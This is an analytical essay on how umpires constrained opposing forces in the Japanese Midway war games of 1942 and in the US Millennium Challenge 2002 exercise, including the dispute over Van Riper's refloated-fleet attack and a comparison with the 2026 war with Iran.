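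The players also found faults in the planned deployment. Steeljaw Scribe's *Countdown to Midway*, a naval blog that draws on *Shattered Sword*, describes a gap in the air searches south of the line from Hawaii to Midway, through which an American force could approach unseen. The gap was real, but the Americans went north-east of Midway instead. Some officers also worried that Yamamoto's battleships would be too far from Nagumo to help him. The monograph's translators took the battleships' planned position to be some 600 miles north-west of the atoll. Nagumo's staff again assured Yamamoto that they could cope, and the position was not changed.

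On 5 May, the day after the first games ended, Imperial General Headquarters issued the order to take Midway. Fuchida recalled that few participants had had time to study the plan before the games. This suggests that the May games were mainly a briefing and a rehearsal, whatever their official purpose. The US Navy was also slow to learn from its games. Rubel notes that games at the US Naval War College in the 1920s and 1930s repeatedly showed that a fleet going to relieve the Philippines would need island bases on the way, and that the navy still took many years to give up the idea of sailing there directly.

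### When a sunk ship may return

Rubel describes a board game in which a small Red force crushed a larger Blue fleet because Red rolled a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row. The chance of that was about three in ten thousand (0.2⁵). A Blue player protested that he was in "a dice game, not a capabilities game". If the game were run a thousand times, such a result would be recognizable as an outlier. Most war games run only once, so one unlikely roll can determine everything that follows. An umpire who lets it stand may teach the players something false.

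The Royal Navy's war-gaming rules of 1921, quoted by the blog Naval Wargames, told umpires to take back a move if the mistake came from the unreal conditions of the table, but not if it could easily happen at sea. The blogger suspects that these rules influenced the Japanese ones, which is possible but undocumented. Applied to the Midway games, the British rule would let an umpire reverse nine hits by a dozen high-flying bombers, because the dice had produced them, but an undetected carrier force on Nagumo's flank would have to stand.

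An umpire may also restore a ship because the players need it for a later phase of the game. According to a reader's comment on Naval Wargames, the historian Alan Zimm argues that the staff wanted to practise the New Caledonia and Fiji operations, and that there was little point in doing so without the *Kaga*. This is the best defence of her return, and the white cell in Millennium Challenge 2002 refloated Blue's ships for a similar reason. Rubel accepts that controllers may impose the conditions a later phase requires, but a game run that way cannot show who would win.

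The need for the *Kaga* was itself a finding, because if the Fiji operation could not go ahead without her, it depended on Japan losing almost nothing at Midway. After the real battle, Japan postponed and then cancelled its advance in the South Pacific because it lacked carriers.

Restoring ships after each phase also hides how risks add up. Suppose a campaign has four operations, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of a crippling loss. An umpire who reverses every such loss because it was unlikely will see four operations without one, even though the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

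A staff that puts a sunk ship back into a game should therefore record the original result beside the corrected one, give the reason for the change, and apply the same reasoning when an unlikely result helps its own side. It should treat everything played afterwards as conditional on the ship's survival, so that nobody later cites the Fiji game as evidence that the Fiji operation was feasible. Most importantly, it should ask whether the ship could have been lost in a more likely way. Dive-bombers from an American carrier were a much more serious threat to the *Akagi* and the *Kaga* than level bombers, and replaying the attack with them would have taken an afternoon.

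Rubel recommends that commanders hear a game's results directly instead of through their staffs, who may soften them. Before Midway this would have changed little, because Yamamoto hosted the games and the losses in the final round were not reversed. His carriers sailed on 27 May, two days after that round ended.

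## Millennium Challenge 2002: the design and the events

Millennium Challenge 2002 is much better documented than the Midway games, which are known from one joint memoir and some hearsay. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine lieutenant general who commanded Red, finished his *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) on 12 August, three days before the exercise ended. The Pentagon kept it secret until April 2024, when it released part of it. Five agencies reviewed the document before its release, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group whose fellow Nate Jones had requested it in 2013. General William Kernan, who was responsible for the exercise, answered reporters' questions a month after it ended. The transcript is *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002).

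The two men agree that Red attacked an American fleet in the first days and sank much of it, that Kernan's controllers restored most of the ships, and that Blue went on to win. They disagree about what the sinking proved, and the surviving accounts differ on how many ships went down.

### An experiment with troops attached

Congress ordered the exercise so that the armed forces could explore the problems they would face in large operations after 2010, and it required both live troops and computer simulation. US Joint Forces Command, a headquarters responsible for getting the four services to fight together, spent two years preparing it. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, which is based on interviews with most of the senior officials, puts the cost at $250 million. From 24 July to 15 August 2002, about 13,500 people took part at nine live training sites and 17 simulation sites across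 the United States.

Most of the fighting was simulated on computers. Each service had written its own simulation programs for its own purposes, and the command joined them into a "federation" so that a missile in one program could hit a ship in another. Garamone (2002), writing the week before the exercise in *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, put the number of programs at 50. Kernan afterwards said there were 42, though the number running sometimes rose to 60. The Navy's programs modelled conventional war on the open sea, but the scenario placed the fleet in a narrow gulf full of merchant ships and airliners.

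About a fifth of the forces took part in live training. Paratroopers of the 82nd Airborne Division, Marines and a handful of the Army's new Stryker armoured vehicles were to carry out a "forcible entry", landing on hostile territory by parachute, transport aircraft and ship. The war in Afghanistan and air patrols over the United States had priority for aircraft, and Kernan could use the large C-17 transports for only 36 hours. The simulated war therefore had to reach the point of invasion by a fixed date. If Blue had been losing then, or had lost its fleet, the troops waiting in North Carolina and California would have had no invasion to take part in.

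### Winning quickly by knowing more

The exercise tested a theory about ending wars faster. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, traced it to a tabletop game about two and a half years earlier. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Shelton, had asked for a way to do in weeks what then took months, and in months what took a year.

The command called its answer "rapid decisive operations". Blue would use military force, diplomacy, economic pressure and information together against the enemy leaders' ability and will to resist. If this worked, the conflict would end before it became a war of attrition.

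"Effects-based operations" was the method for planning such a campaign. Planners start from what the enemy should do, or should become unable to do, and work back to the actions most likely to bring that about, whereas a traditional plan lists things to destroy. In an example Cash gave from the exercise, Red's commander depended on oil revenue, so Blue stopped oil production by knocking out its electricity supply and left most of the oil industry standing.

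Planners can only work backwards like this if they know what causes what inside the enemy's country. "Operational net assessment" was supposed to provide that knowledge. Analysts merged intelligence that the services and agencies kept in separate systems, seven of them by Cash's count, and arranged it as causes and effects to predict what would follow from Blue's actions. In 2002 people still did most of this by hand. Cash conceded that the command had promoted operational net assessment as "a know-all, see-all tool", which he thought unfortunate.

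In *Millennium Challenge 2002*, Myers (2002), an analyst at the command, states the hypothesis that combined these ideas. A better headquarters, informed by an operational net assessment and planning by effects, would enable the American forces of 2007 to conduct rapid decisive operations against a determined enemy of the same year. This depended on Blue predicting how the enemy would react. Before the exercise, Kernan told reporters that he wanted to know more about an adversary "than he knows about himself". A fair trial therefore needed a Red that kept secrets and acted in ways the assessment had not predicted.

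### The two teams

Blue had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell of the US Army, and Red had 90. Bell and his headquarters, III Corps from Fort Hood, Texas, were late substitutes for a corps that had gone to Afghanistan in June. A standing team of 55 specialists from Joint Forces Command prepared them in less than two weeks. Kernan counted this as early proof that such a team was worth having. It is one of the better-supported results, because the substitution was unplanned and Red had no part in the preparation.

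Blue also had an airborne laser and other systems that the Pentagon did not expect to have by 2007. By Van Riper's count, Blue's ships fired 67 more ballistic missile interceptors than would have existed even if the first batch had arrived a year early. Red's staff, by contrast, had to justify every weapon they asked for, so Red received only what it could plausibly own in 2007.

Kernan chose Van Riper himself. He told Zenko that he wanted a "devious sort of guy" who was also a solid professional, and told reporters that he had picked Van Riper because he was controversial. Van Riper was a prominent sceptic of the idea that better sensors and networks would transform war, and he feared that American forces might soon rely on these untested ideas in Iraq. He meant to win and, in doing so, to expose the concepts' flaws. His report therefore comes from someone who already doubted the theory,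 though Kernan knew this when he appointed him.

Van Riper had also played Red the previous year, in the experiment Unified Vision 2001, as the leader of a landlocked regional power with 21 ballistic missiles buried deep underground. At a crucial point, according to Zenko, the white cell told him that Blue had destroyed all 21, although Blue's commander had never found out where they were. The controllers had assumed that future American sensors would find them. The command then reported to Congress that the experiment had corroborated effects-based operations. When Van Riper objected, he was assured that "next year will be a free play and honest exercise".

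Myers gives a tidier account, in which the findings of Unified Vision helped develop a concept that was ready for rigorous analysis by 2002. The two accounts are compatible if the command learned something about headquarters organisation from the event, which seems likely. But the experiment could not show that Blue would find buried missiles, because the controllers assumed that it could.

Kernan repeated the promise in public on 18 July 2002, six days before the start. "This is free play," he said, adding that the opposing force had the ability to win. The promise was probably sincere. Gallup, Schacher and Jensen (2003), who had no stake in Van Riper's quarrel, complain in *Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet* that Joint Forces Command chose "nearly complete free-play". They were evaluating the Navy's own experiment inside the larger one, and they wanted less freedom in the exercise than Van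 Riper did because free play made it impossible to run the same event twice under the same conditions.

### A rogue general on the Gulf

The scenario was set in 2007, in an unnamed country that most participants took to be Iran or Iraq. Its government was weak, and a renegade general controlled more than half its territory. He had chemical weapons, links to several terrorist groups, and troops on four disputed islands at the mouth of the Gulf. The country had also suffered a severe earthquake, according to Ynet's *How Iran defeated the US in a war*, a recent retelling. Blue's aims were to secure the shipping lanes, eliminate the weapons and make Red give up its ambition to dominate the region.

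Van Riper played the general, and a diplomat with the rank of ambassador played the country's Supreme Leader. The two men hid their real intentions from each other. The controllers had disconnected Van Riper's computer from Blue's systems, so he had no access to Blue's data. He followed the outside world through a simulated television news channel.

The Red commander planned to confuse Blue about who was in charge, keep its forces from getting close, and attack where its technology gave it least protection. He planned to use fishing boats, pirates, captured freighters and terrorists as well as missiles and aircraft. He could not contest Blue's arrival, because the controllers skipped the 17 days in which the American ships sailed to the Gulf and began the exercise with them already there. Red therefore had no chance to carry out its plan to lay mines and fire on the ships from merchant vessels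 during the voyage.

Van Riper assumed Blue could intercept almost anything Red sent electronically, so his officers used radio only for urgent tactical messages or routine business. Couriers carried the most sensitive orders, and control towers cleared aircraft for take-off with flashing lights. He relied on general instructions and on commanders who had known each other for years, and his motto was "in command and out of control".

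The controllers had assumed that once Blue destroyed Red's communications centres, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could tap. An American headquarters might well have done so. Van Riper called this assumption a "mirror image" of Blue. The controllers dropped it only after detailed briefings on how Red actually worked, although that information had been in Blue's own net assessment from the start.

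### Why Red struck first

On 23 July, the day before the official start, Blue sent Red's government a formal warning that American forces would use "all necessary means" to stop a list of activities by the general's forces. Van Riper replied the next day. On 25 July, a partnership of Gulf states and the United States issued a declaration with eight demands that Red had to meet by 10 a.m. Eastern time on 27 July. According to Zenko, the last demand was that Red surrender.

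Van Riper's report gives his reasons for attacking before the deadline:

- The United States had announced since June 2002 that it would strike first against threats, and rapid decisive operations were dangerous to any country that let Blue begin them.
- Blue had large forces inside the Gulf and had set what looked to him like an hour for the attack.
- He had twice tried to open talks and had got nowhere.
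- On the morning of 27 July a second group of amphibious ships, which carry Marines and their landing craft, was passing through the strait.

He also had evidence that Blue was not expecting an attack. On 26 July he had sent up about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, keeping them over land, and Blue had not reacted.

Red's decision was reasonable on these facts. A commander who expects an overwhelming attack within hours, and whose missiles and aircraft would be its first targets, loses most of his strength by waiting. This reasoning depends on Van Riper's assumption that the ultimatum set a timetable for war, which Blue never confirmed. He asked afterwards why Blue had announced a time if it meant to attack, and why it had refused to talk even as a cover for its plans.

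The strike very probably came on the morning of 27 July. His report does not date it explicitly, but it records the destruction of 12 Red ballistic missiles between 7.01 and 7.14 a.m. Eastern time that day, nearly three hours before the deadline.

Red fired missiles from land-based launchers, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence. At the same time, speedboats packed with explosives rushed the fleet. The ships' Aegis system, which tracks incoming missiles and guides the interceptors that shoot them down, had too many targets to handle at once. Van Riper told Zenko, "The whole thing was over in five, maybe ten minutes."

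Blue had warning signs of the strike. An intelligence summary from its own assessment, dated 15 July, noted that Red was practising flights by groups of aircraft over water, and judged that this fitted training for several kinds of missile to reach one valuable ship at almost the same moment. Cash, who could watch both sides, said the controllers saw the strike coming and wondered why Blue's staff did not. He said Bell had sensed something from talking to his fellow commanders, but his staff's recommendations did not match his instinct. Cash blamed the net assessment, along with rules that made the staff use new tools with old planning procedures. He had an interest in treating the disaster as useful data, but blaming the net assessment was still a damaging admission about one of the three ideas being tested.

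### Sixteen ships, nineteen or four

Soon after the exercise, Van Riper disclosed that Red had destroyed 16 ships, including the aircraft carrier, an Aegis cruiser and five amphibious ships, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* (2002). Joint Forces Command declined to confirm any details. Zenko reports 19 ships sunk, including several cruisers, as does Jones in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*.

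Van Riper's report compares two assessments of the damage to each ship. One came from a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface ships, who had commanded a group that taught sailors damage control and firefighting. He judged what the simulated hits would have done to each vessel, and distinguished ships destroyed from ships put out of action. The other was the controllers' official ruling that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. The controllers ruled that several vessels the officer considered out of action were fully operational. They ruled some ships only damaged, including the amphibious ship *Cleveland*.

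The expert's two categories may explain part of the gap between 16 and 19, since counting disabled ships as sunk gives a higher total. This is a guess, because neither Zenko nor Jones explains how he counted.

Van Riper wrote that the controllers had "re-engineered" their figure of four from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue the exercise. If so, it does not estimate what the attack would have done and should not be presented as a more cautious estimate than 16 or 19. Kernan's explanation also suggests this, since he told Zenko that he restored the fleet because the landings had to go ahead.

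The simulation did favour Red in at least one respect. After the attack, technicians found that a fault in how the linked programs worked together had prevented Blue from shooting down any missile launched from an aircraft. The expert then removed every hit by an air-launched missile from the results. This was the most generous correction possible, because it assumed that Blue would have stopped them all. It saved one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. Weapons launched from land or sea accounted for the other losses.

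Kernan named two other artificial features that this correction does not affect. The live ships had to keep to fixed lanes close to the Californian coast, and the software moved their simulated counterparts to match, so the simulated fleet in the Gulf sat within sight of the shore instead of beyond the horizon, where the Navy said it would normally fight. The ships' automatic defences had also begun firing on simulated airliners and merchant ships, so the controllers switched them off. Kernan thought this might have contributed to the losses from cruise missiles, but said he had not had a chance to examine what happened. Gallup and colleagues add that the operators at the simulation consoles had to direct their own ships in combat, so one operator's poor tactics could lose a ship.

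The expert's count, corrected for one fault, is therefore a fair reading of the simulation's results but an uncertain guide to what would have happened to a real fleet. Another run, with the ships further out and their defences working, would have been needed to settle the matter. These problems affect Cash's evidence about the failure of warning much less, because neither the ships' position nor their defences influenced whether Blue's staff expected an attack.

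### Refloating the fleet

Gary Luck, the retired Army general who led the white cell, called Kernan to say that Van Riper had "just slimed all of the ships". The landing troops were already waiting for their orders. Kernan told the white cell to put the ships back, and Blue, now more alert, repelled Red's later attacks.

According to Jones, Van Riper heard a different reason, that a controller had ruled the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war. The reason matters, as it did with the *Kaga* in the Japanese games. Red's attack still counts as a finding if the ships returned only because the landings needed them, but not if the attack was impossible.

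On 29 July, as the live landings approached, Van Riper announced that he would use nerve gas the next day if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused to allow it. That day the director also began bypassing Van Riper and sending instructions about Red's forces to his chief of staff, a retired Army colonel. The official explanation was that Blue had not yet created the conditions for a forced landing, so the controllers had to adjust Red's positions to keep the exercise moving and match the live events. A controller wrote to the team that evening that they were up against a real-world event that was driving the simulations. Among other things, the controllers now decided which of Red's air-defence radars would switch on for Blue to destroy.

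Van Riper took his complaint to Kernan, who told him that he was playing out of character. Van Riper then told his team to follow the chief of staff's orders and stepped down as commander six days into the exercise, though he stayed on as an adviser for the remaining 17 days. Newspapers reported that he had resigned in protest. According to his own report, he had already lost control by then, and from 29 July Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive enemy".

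### The end state

Blue's transport aircraft flew in on the night of 30 July, and Van Riper dated the real start of its offensive to 3 August. On 5 August the controllers told Red's team that Blue could not assemble enough force to take all four disputed islands, and directed the team to script the surrender of two of them. Blue also could not find Red's general with its sensors, so the controllers supplied his location every day from 5 August until 9 August, when a special-forces raid killed him as scheduled.

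According to Zenko, Blue had achieved most of its aims by 15 August. It had destroyed Red's air and naval forces, reopened the shipping lanes and captured or neutralised the chemical weapons. Red's regime survived, but with much less influence over its neighbours. Van Riper pointed out that Red still held the southern mainland when the fighting stopped, and that Blue had needed 23 days just to bring in enough forces and begin its offensive. He considered this neither rapid nor decisive.

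Joint Forces Command's 752-page final report became public about a decade later. Its opening summary, in the Hoover Institution's copy, calls the event a major milestone and the most realistic assessment of the command's concepts to date. Later in the report, the command acknowledges that it constrained Red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this ensured a Blue victory. Van Riper had written much the same in August 2002, saying the result was fixed no later than 31 July.

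In September, Kernan was more selective than some of his colleagues' public statements suggested. He considered only two of the four main concepts ready to go forward for approval: the standing headquarters and a group to coordinate with civilian agencies. Effects-based operations needed more work, and the tools for operational net assessment did not yet exist. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, sent Kernan a note asking what he had learned from the exercise that "we ought to apply to Iraq". American forces invaded Iraq the following March.

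## Millennium Challenge 2002: the dispute over the limits on Red

Van Riper's dispute with Joint Forces Command covered much more than the refloated fleet. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* lists 22 numbered entries, most of them limits on what Red could do, and gives his judgement of how badly each would distort the command's assessment of its concepts. He called these judgements subjective, and he rated the effect of five entries minor or minimal.

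The table gives the main limits in rough order of time, with the reasons the controllers gave him.

| What the controllers did | Their reason | Van Riper's rating of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Barred Red from starting significant attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. | Too few staff to run Blue's side round the clock | Significant |
| Let Red fire ballistic missiles only at set hours, with advance notice | The simulation was tied to real-world systems | Significant |
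| Skipped the 17 days in which Blue's first forces reached the Gulf | Blue could not revise its orders in the interval | Moderate |
| Stopped Red, for the first two days, from obscuring who was in charge | Too few officials free to play Blue's diplomacy | Significant |
| Refused to let terrorists shoot down an airliner carrying Blue's forces | The computer running Blue's deployment could not stop | Moderate to significant |
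| Refused to let Red use chemical weapons | Out of character; later, secrecy rules | Significant |
| Directed Red's forces from 29 July, including its air defences | Blue was not ready for the live landings | Very significant |
| Scripted the surrender of two islands | Blue could not gather enough force to take all four | Moderate by itself |
| Gave Blue the location of Red's general and scheduled his death | Blue's sensors could not find him | Very significant |
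| Ran a simulated news channel that favoured Blue | None recorded | Minor |

### Night attacks, missile hours and air defences

The night rule applied for half of every day. The controllers changed it on 28 July and again early on 29 July. The last version let Blue's ground troops start a fight after dark, while Red's could only defend themselves. Van Riper thought the rule did significant harm because Blue never had to cope with a realistic level of fighting around the clock. He thought the changes to it merely distracted his staff. In its final report, quoted by Zenko, Joint Forces Command conceded that the changes caused some confusion and may have given Blue an advantage.

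The missile rule may have set the timing of Red's surprise attack. One of the permitted periods opened at 11.00, and on 27 July Blue's defences destroyed the first of Red's ballistic missiles at 11.01 Greenwich time. If the permitted hours were also in Greenwich time, Red fired almost as soon as the rules allowed. The controllers would have known the timing in advance, which fits Cash's statement that they saw the attack coming.

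Before the airborne landing on 30 July, the controllers had to disable Red's air defences. A message of 29 July listed the surviving missile batteries, several of which were to keep their radars on for 13 hours to "absorb" the strikes expected from Blue. If any survived, the controllers would turn them off over the next two hours. That evening one battery was still active close to the aircraft's route, and a controller wrote that it would probably have to be turned off too. According to Zenko, the white cell also forbade Red to fire on C-130 transports or the Marines' V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting propellers. The Marines would not have the V-22 for another five years, and Van Riper expected even crude radars to detect its 38-foot propellers.

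### Nerve gas and the general's character

Red asked more than once to use sarin, a nerve gas, and got different answers. On 29 July, the exercise director told Van Riper that a chemical attack did not match the mindset of the general he was playing. When Red's acting commander asked again on 1 August, the controllers said that Blue's response would involve information too secret for the exercise. Two days later Blue's senior mentor, Van Riper's counterpart on the other side, took control of where Red kept the weapons.

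Kernan gave a third reason in the 17 September press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*. He said that in a real war, American commanders would wait for a chemical agent to clear or land somewhere else. They could do neither in the exercise, because the large transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours and the training areas were fixed. His example was a persistent agent, which contaminates the ground for days. Sarin evaporates much faster, but even a half-day delay would have used a third of the available time. This is the most convincing of the three reasons, and it is unrelated to how a real enemy would behave.

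Cash told reporters that his staff had worked at some length on the renegade general's persona, that Van Riper did not share it, and that using chemical weapons as Van Riper wanted "made no sense" for that persona. Van Riper had already written in August that he used the persona supplied by the "World Class Adversary" group in J-9, the directorate Cash headed, and that it clearly included a willingness to use chemical weapons if Blue's ground forces attacked the mainland. If Van Riper read the persona correctly, it was the controllers who departed from the official view of the enemy.

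The scripted surrender of the islands is weaker evidence for Van Riper's side than it looks, as he acknowledged. He offered three explanations for Blue's shortage of force: the designers had made Red too strong, the operational net assessment had failed to show Blue where to concentrate, or the simulation had left Red with more troops than it should have had. Only the second explanation counts against the command's concepts, and he did not claim to know which was right.

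### The telephone assumption

In all these cases the controllers knew they were overruling Red. They also once limited Red because of a belief about how it would fight, a belief Van Riper called a Blue "mirror image" of Red.

The intelligence scripting cell, a group of controllers, had to work out what Blue's attacks did to Red's communications. The cell used a computer model called DICE to estimate the damage, but someone still had to decide what Red's officers would do afterwards. The cell had an "ingrained belief", in Van Riper's words, that Red would automatically turn to phones that Blue could tap. If the cell had written its script on that assumption, Blue's staff would have read intercepts of conversations that Red's officers never had.

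Red's commander had planned to avoid this. He relied on couriers and discouraged the use of phones for all but the most routine traffic, and even that was in code. The controllers had pointed out these methods in material they wrote during the exercise. By Van Riper's account, Blue kept relying on its usual technical means. So both the controllers and Blue's staff had the right information and did not use it, much like the analysts in Ben-Zvi's study of surprise attacks.

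The controllers were wrong to treat Red's switch from couriers to phones as automatic when Red's commander was available to ask. It would have been reasonable, even useful, to assume that some Red officers would slip, since couriers are slow and a commander whose bases are being bombed may well pick up a phone.

Van Riper made the wider complaint to the press that the controllers "refused to accept that we'd do anything they wouldn't do in the west". *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), an unsigned blog post, compares the command's public replies with the complaints and accepts several of them, but finds no reply to this complaint.

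### The generals' defence

Kernan and Cash did not deny that they had constrained Red. At the September briefing Kernan argued that critics had mistaken an experiment for an exercise. He said the organisers of an experiment have to create the conditions needed to observe what they are testing. He conceded that from Van Riper's narrower point of view, which treated the event as an exercise, "an awful lot of what [Van Riper] had to say was valid".

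He added that opposing forces are always constrained. In a real campaign an American commander takes as long as he needs to prepare an attack, but in an exercise with an end date someone has to force the pace. Simulated units are easy to reset, unlike real troops. Kernan regretted having promised "free play". Cash compared Red's role with that of the opposing force at the Army's National Training Center, which he had commanded. That force's soldiers are free to act, he said, but its commander's job is to create a set condition for the visiting unit.

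The raid on the chemical weapons was Kernan's best example of scripting that served a purpose. Blue had not yet created the conditions for such a raid, so the controllers pushed Blue's commander into a risky one. Kernan said he was less interested in whether the raid succeeded than in whether Blue's headquarters could gather the intelligence, decide, and pass the plan down to small units very quickly. Controllers can set the enemy's position and still learn how long a staff takes to plan an attack on it.

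Other officers defended the return of the ships on similar grounds. General Peter Pace, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that if he were killed on the first day, he could either do nothing for the next 13 or be brought back to life and provide 13 more days of experiment. Kernan's deputy, Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, said that the organisers of an event this size must script some things to bring it all together.

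Kernan also hinted at a more serious objection to Red's conduct. Van Riper, he said, was "a pretty slick fellow" who knew exactly when the controllers would have to do certain things. If Red timed its chemical attack to the dates when real aircraft were available, it was exploiting the exercise's schedule, which no real enemy could do, and that would justify overruling it. But minutes earlier Kernan had said that Van Riper was not privy to some of the timetable, because he had chosen to concentrate on Red. Van Riper wrote that the controllers had cut his computer off from their data. He may have guessed the date from Blue's visible preparations, as a real enemy might, or from what everyone in the building knew about the live landings, and neither man's account settles which.

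### An experiment that had to succeed

Kernan was making the experiment argument before the event went wrong. Garamone reported before it began that Kernan was stressing that it was an experiment and expected some of the things under test to fail. But the argument helps Van Riper more than it helps Kernan. A unit practising a task may need a guaranteed enemy, but testing a hypothesis about beating a determined adversary requires an adversary who can show that it is wrong.

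Van Riper quotes the command's analysis plan for the experiment, which defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of rapid decisive operations. That definition did not include rejecting the concept. Cash told reporters that an experimenter wants a concept to fail and works hard to make it fail. He said that red-teaming, meaning attacking an idea from the day it is first written down, was a separate job from playing the enemy, and he accused Van Riper of confusing the two. The distinction is a good one, and the command did have another red team working on its concepts. But the hypothesis was about defeating an enemy in the field, and only Red could show what happened when the enemy responded.

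The shortage of time and aircraft explains the worst limits of 29 and 30 July quite well. It explains less well the islands' surrender and the general's death, which the controllers scripted after the airborne landing. The experiment was supposed to test whether Blue could gather the forces and find its target. Pace's argument is likewise a good reason to put the ships back, but the 13 extra days were less useful as an experiment if Red could no longer choose its moves.

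Kernan himself said he would prefer to run most such experiments in simulation, where the organisers can stop when something fails, assess it and try again. Joint Forces Command could have let the simulated war continue with the fleet sunk while the paratroopers practised their landing separately. But Congress had required the experiment to combine live forces and simulation, and separating them would have defeated much of the purpose. The command could still have replayed the attack of 27 July with the ships further out to sea.

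Van Riper's position has a weakness too. He concluded that the event could count only as a training exercise that had perhaps improved some procedures. If so, the sinking of the fleet was not an experimental result either, though he plainly thought it was. His evidence fits better with the view that Red was partly free until 29 July and hardly free afterwards. He also saw only Red's side. For example, he reported an almost complete lack of Blue propaganda, but the controllers later told him that Blue had produced plenty and that for some reason nobody had passed it on to Red. He did accept some scripting. He wrote that the controllers could not have let peace talks succeed, or there would have been no war to experiment with, but he objected that Blue never even began them.

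Zenko blames both sides. He calls the popular version misleading because it mostly comes from Van Riper, who distrusted the event's organisers as well as its concepts. Joint Forces Command and Rumsfeld's office were just as determined to confirm the ideas behind their plans to transform the armed forces. Zenko thinks the shortcomings were inevitable, given Congress's demands, differing understandings of the objectives, and unclear lines of authority.

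The word "inevitable" excuses the organisers too much. Congress required live troops, but it did not require the organisers to promise free play six days before the start. Nor did it require senior officials to tell the press afterwards, as Zenko says they did, that the event had validated every major concept. Van Riper gave six printed copies of his report to the command's leaders and never got a reply. But Bell, the Blue commander whose fleet he sank, told Zenko that Van Riper had done exactly what he was supposed to do. Bell set up at least 20 red teams in his later commands.

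### Which results survive

Blue's victory is the first result to discard, because the command admitted in its final report that it had scripted the end state. It said it did so to create the conditions for "transition operations", the handover after the fighting, which it also wanted to examine. According to Zenko, the command also admitted in the report that Blue won mainly because its forces were larger and better. Even an unscripted victory would therefore have been poor evidence for the new concepts, since a stronger force might well have won without them.

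Blue's defence against ballistic missiles was similarly uninformative, because it relied on interceptors that would not yet have existed in 2007. Van Riper wrote that nobody should draw any conclusion from its success.

Two special-forces raids deserve more suspicion than they got. At a review on 1 August, Bell cited a raid on a terrorist group called Black Star as a sign that operational net assessment could let a small force replace a large one. Van Riper wrote that Blue got the intelligence from special-operations staff among the controllers, not from the assessment, and that someone later worked backwards to connect it to the database. The controllers then arranged a second raid by bringing Red's general and the head of Black Star together so that Blue could attack them.

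At the September briefing, Cash told reporters that Blue's commander had struggled to choose between a large conventional attack and going after two individuals. He said the net assessment had persuaded the commander to go after the individuals, and that the commander had emphasized this at a review. Cash did not name the two individuals, but the details closely match these raids. If he was describing the same raids, Cash's best example of the concept working was an event the controllers had supplied.

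By contrast, the failures of the net assessment still count as evidence, because nobody scripted them. Blue's staff missed the preparations for the attack of 27 July although the information was available. Van Riper adds that Blue planned its flight of 30 July without realising that its earlier strikes had already destroyed all of Red's SA-20s, the long-range anti-aircraft missiles it feared. Blue was supposed to be good at foreseeing indirect effects, but in the same operation one of its actions indirectly cut off civilians' medical care, and some of them died in the simulation. Red's propaganda then exploited the deaths, and Blue moved its surveillance away at a critical time.

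According to Van Riper, Blue's commander bombed the last chemical storage site on 5 August to avoid losing more of his own troops, and the controllers ruled that the bombs had destroyed all the chemicals without causing casualties. At the September briefing, Kernan described a strike that had "horrific effects" on civilians because the officer who chose the munition lacked the right intelligence. This was probably the same attack, though Kernan said the decision never reached the Blue commander. If so, the command drew its lesson from casualties that its controllers had ruled did not happen.

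The claims about headquarters and communications also hold up fairly well. Bell planned and directed the landings partly from a C-17 flying from Virginia to California, in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders and out of contact for only about 15 minutes. Red's radars did not affect whether the communications system worked, but the flight is little evidence of how it would perform against an enemy trying to jam it. According to *Did MC 02 validate anything, or was Van Riper right?* (2006), from the same unsigned blog, the command recommended in October 2002 that the military "invest now" in standing joint headquarters. Evidence from the event could support that recommendation, because the late change of corps had given the standing team a real problem to solve.

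Kernan did not think effects-based operations was ready, but he expected it to become the country's future doctrine for joint warfare. In an interview with the television programme Nova, which a blogger reprints in *The Millennium Challenge Of 2002* (2025), Van Riper said he was angry about the wasted $250 million and angrier still that an idea nobody had truly validated was going out to the forces. According to a post reprinted in OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail*, he called on Joint Forces Command to state publicly how the experiment had influenced official thinking about the concept. In August 2008 General James Mattis, who by then led the command, told it to stop using the terms and concepts of effects-based operations and operational net assessment. His decision was consistent with Van Riper's criticism, but it can't be attributed to Van Riper's report because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan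 had intervened.

The loss of the fleet falls in between. Jones reports that the command's final account called it only "moderately unsuccessful", which is far too mild for losing a carrier group in a simulation. But the ships had been forced to stay near the coast and their self-defence programs were disabled, so it is doubtful how many would have sunk. Kernan told reporters that those programs had attacked simulated commercial traffic, which "wouldn't happen" in reality. He was too confident, because in July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had the same Aegis system, mistook an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Crowded waters do cause trouble for a ship's defences, but a program that fires at everything is not a fair model of that trouble.

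### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. About two months into the war, Just Security published an opinion article, *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran*, which presents the war as Millennium Challenge repeated with real weapons and argues that Van Riper's report accurately predicted what an enemy in Iran's position would do.

The parallel with 2026 fails at Red's first strike, the event for which the exercise is famous. In 2002 Red made a surprise attack on ships already inside the Gulf while its own forces were intact. Iran never made such an attack in 2026, because the United States and Israel struck first, with more than a thousand sorties in 24 hours, and destroyed most of its conventional fleet before it could put to sea.

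The article is highly critical of American planning, yet it mentions no American warship sunk or disabled in those two months, and such a loss would have been its best evidence. The Navy also reported no hits on its destroyers in the Red Sea, where from late 2023 they shot down missiles and drones launched by Yemen's Houthi movement for more than a year. The clutter did lead to one mistake in December 2024, when the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter.

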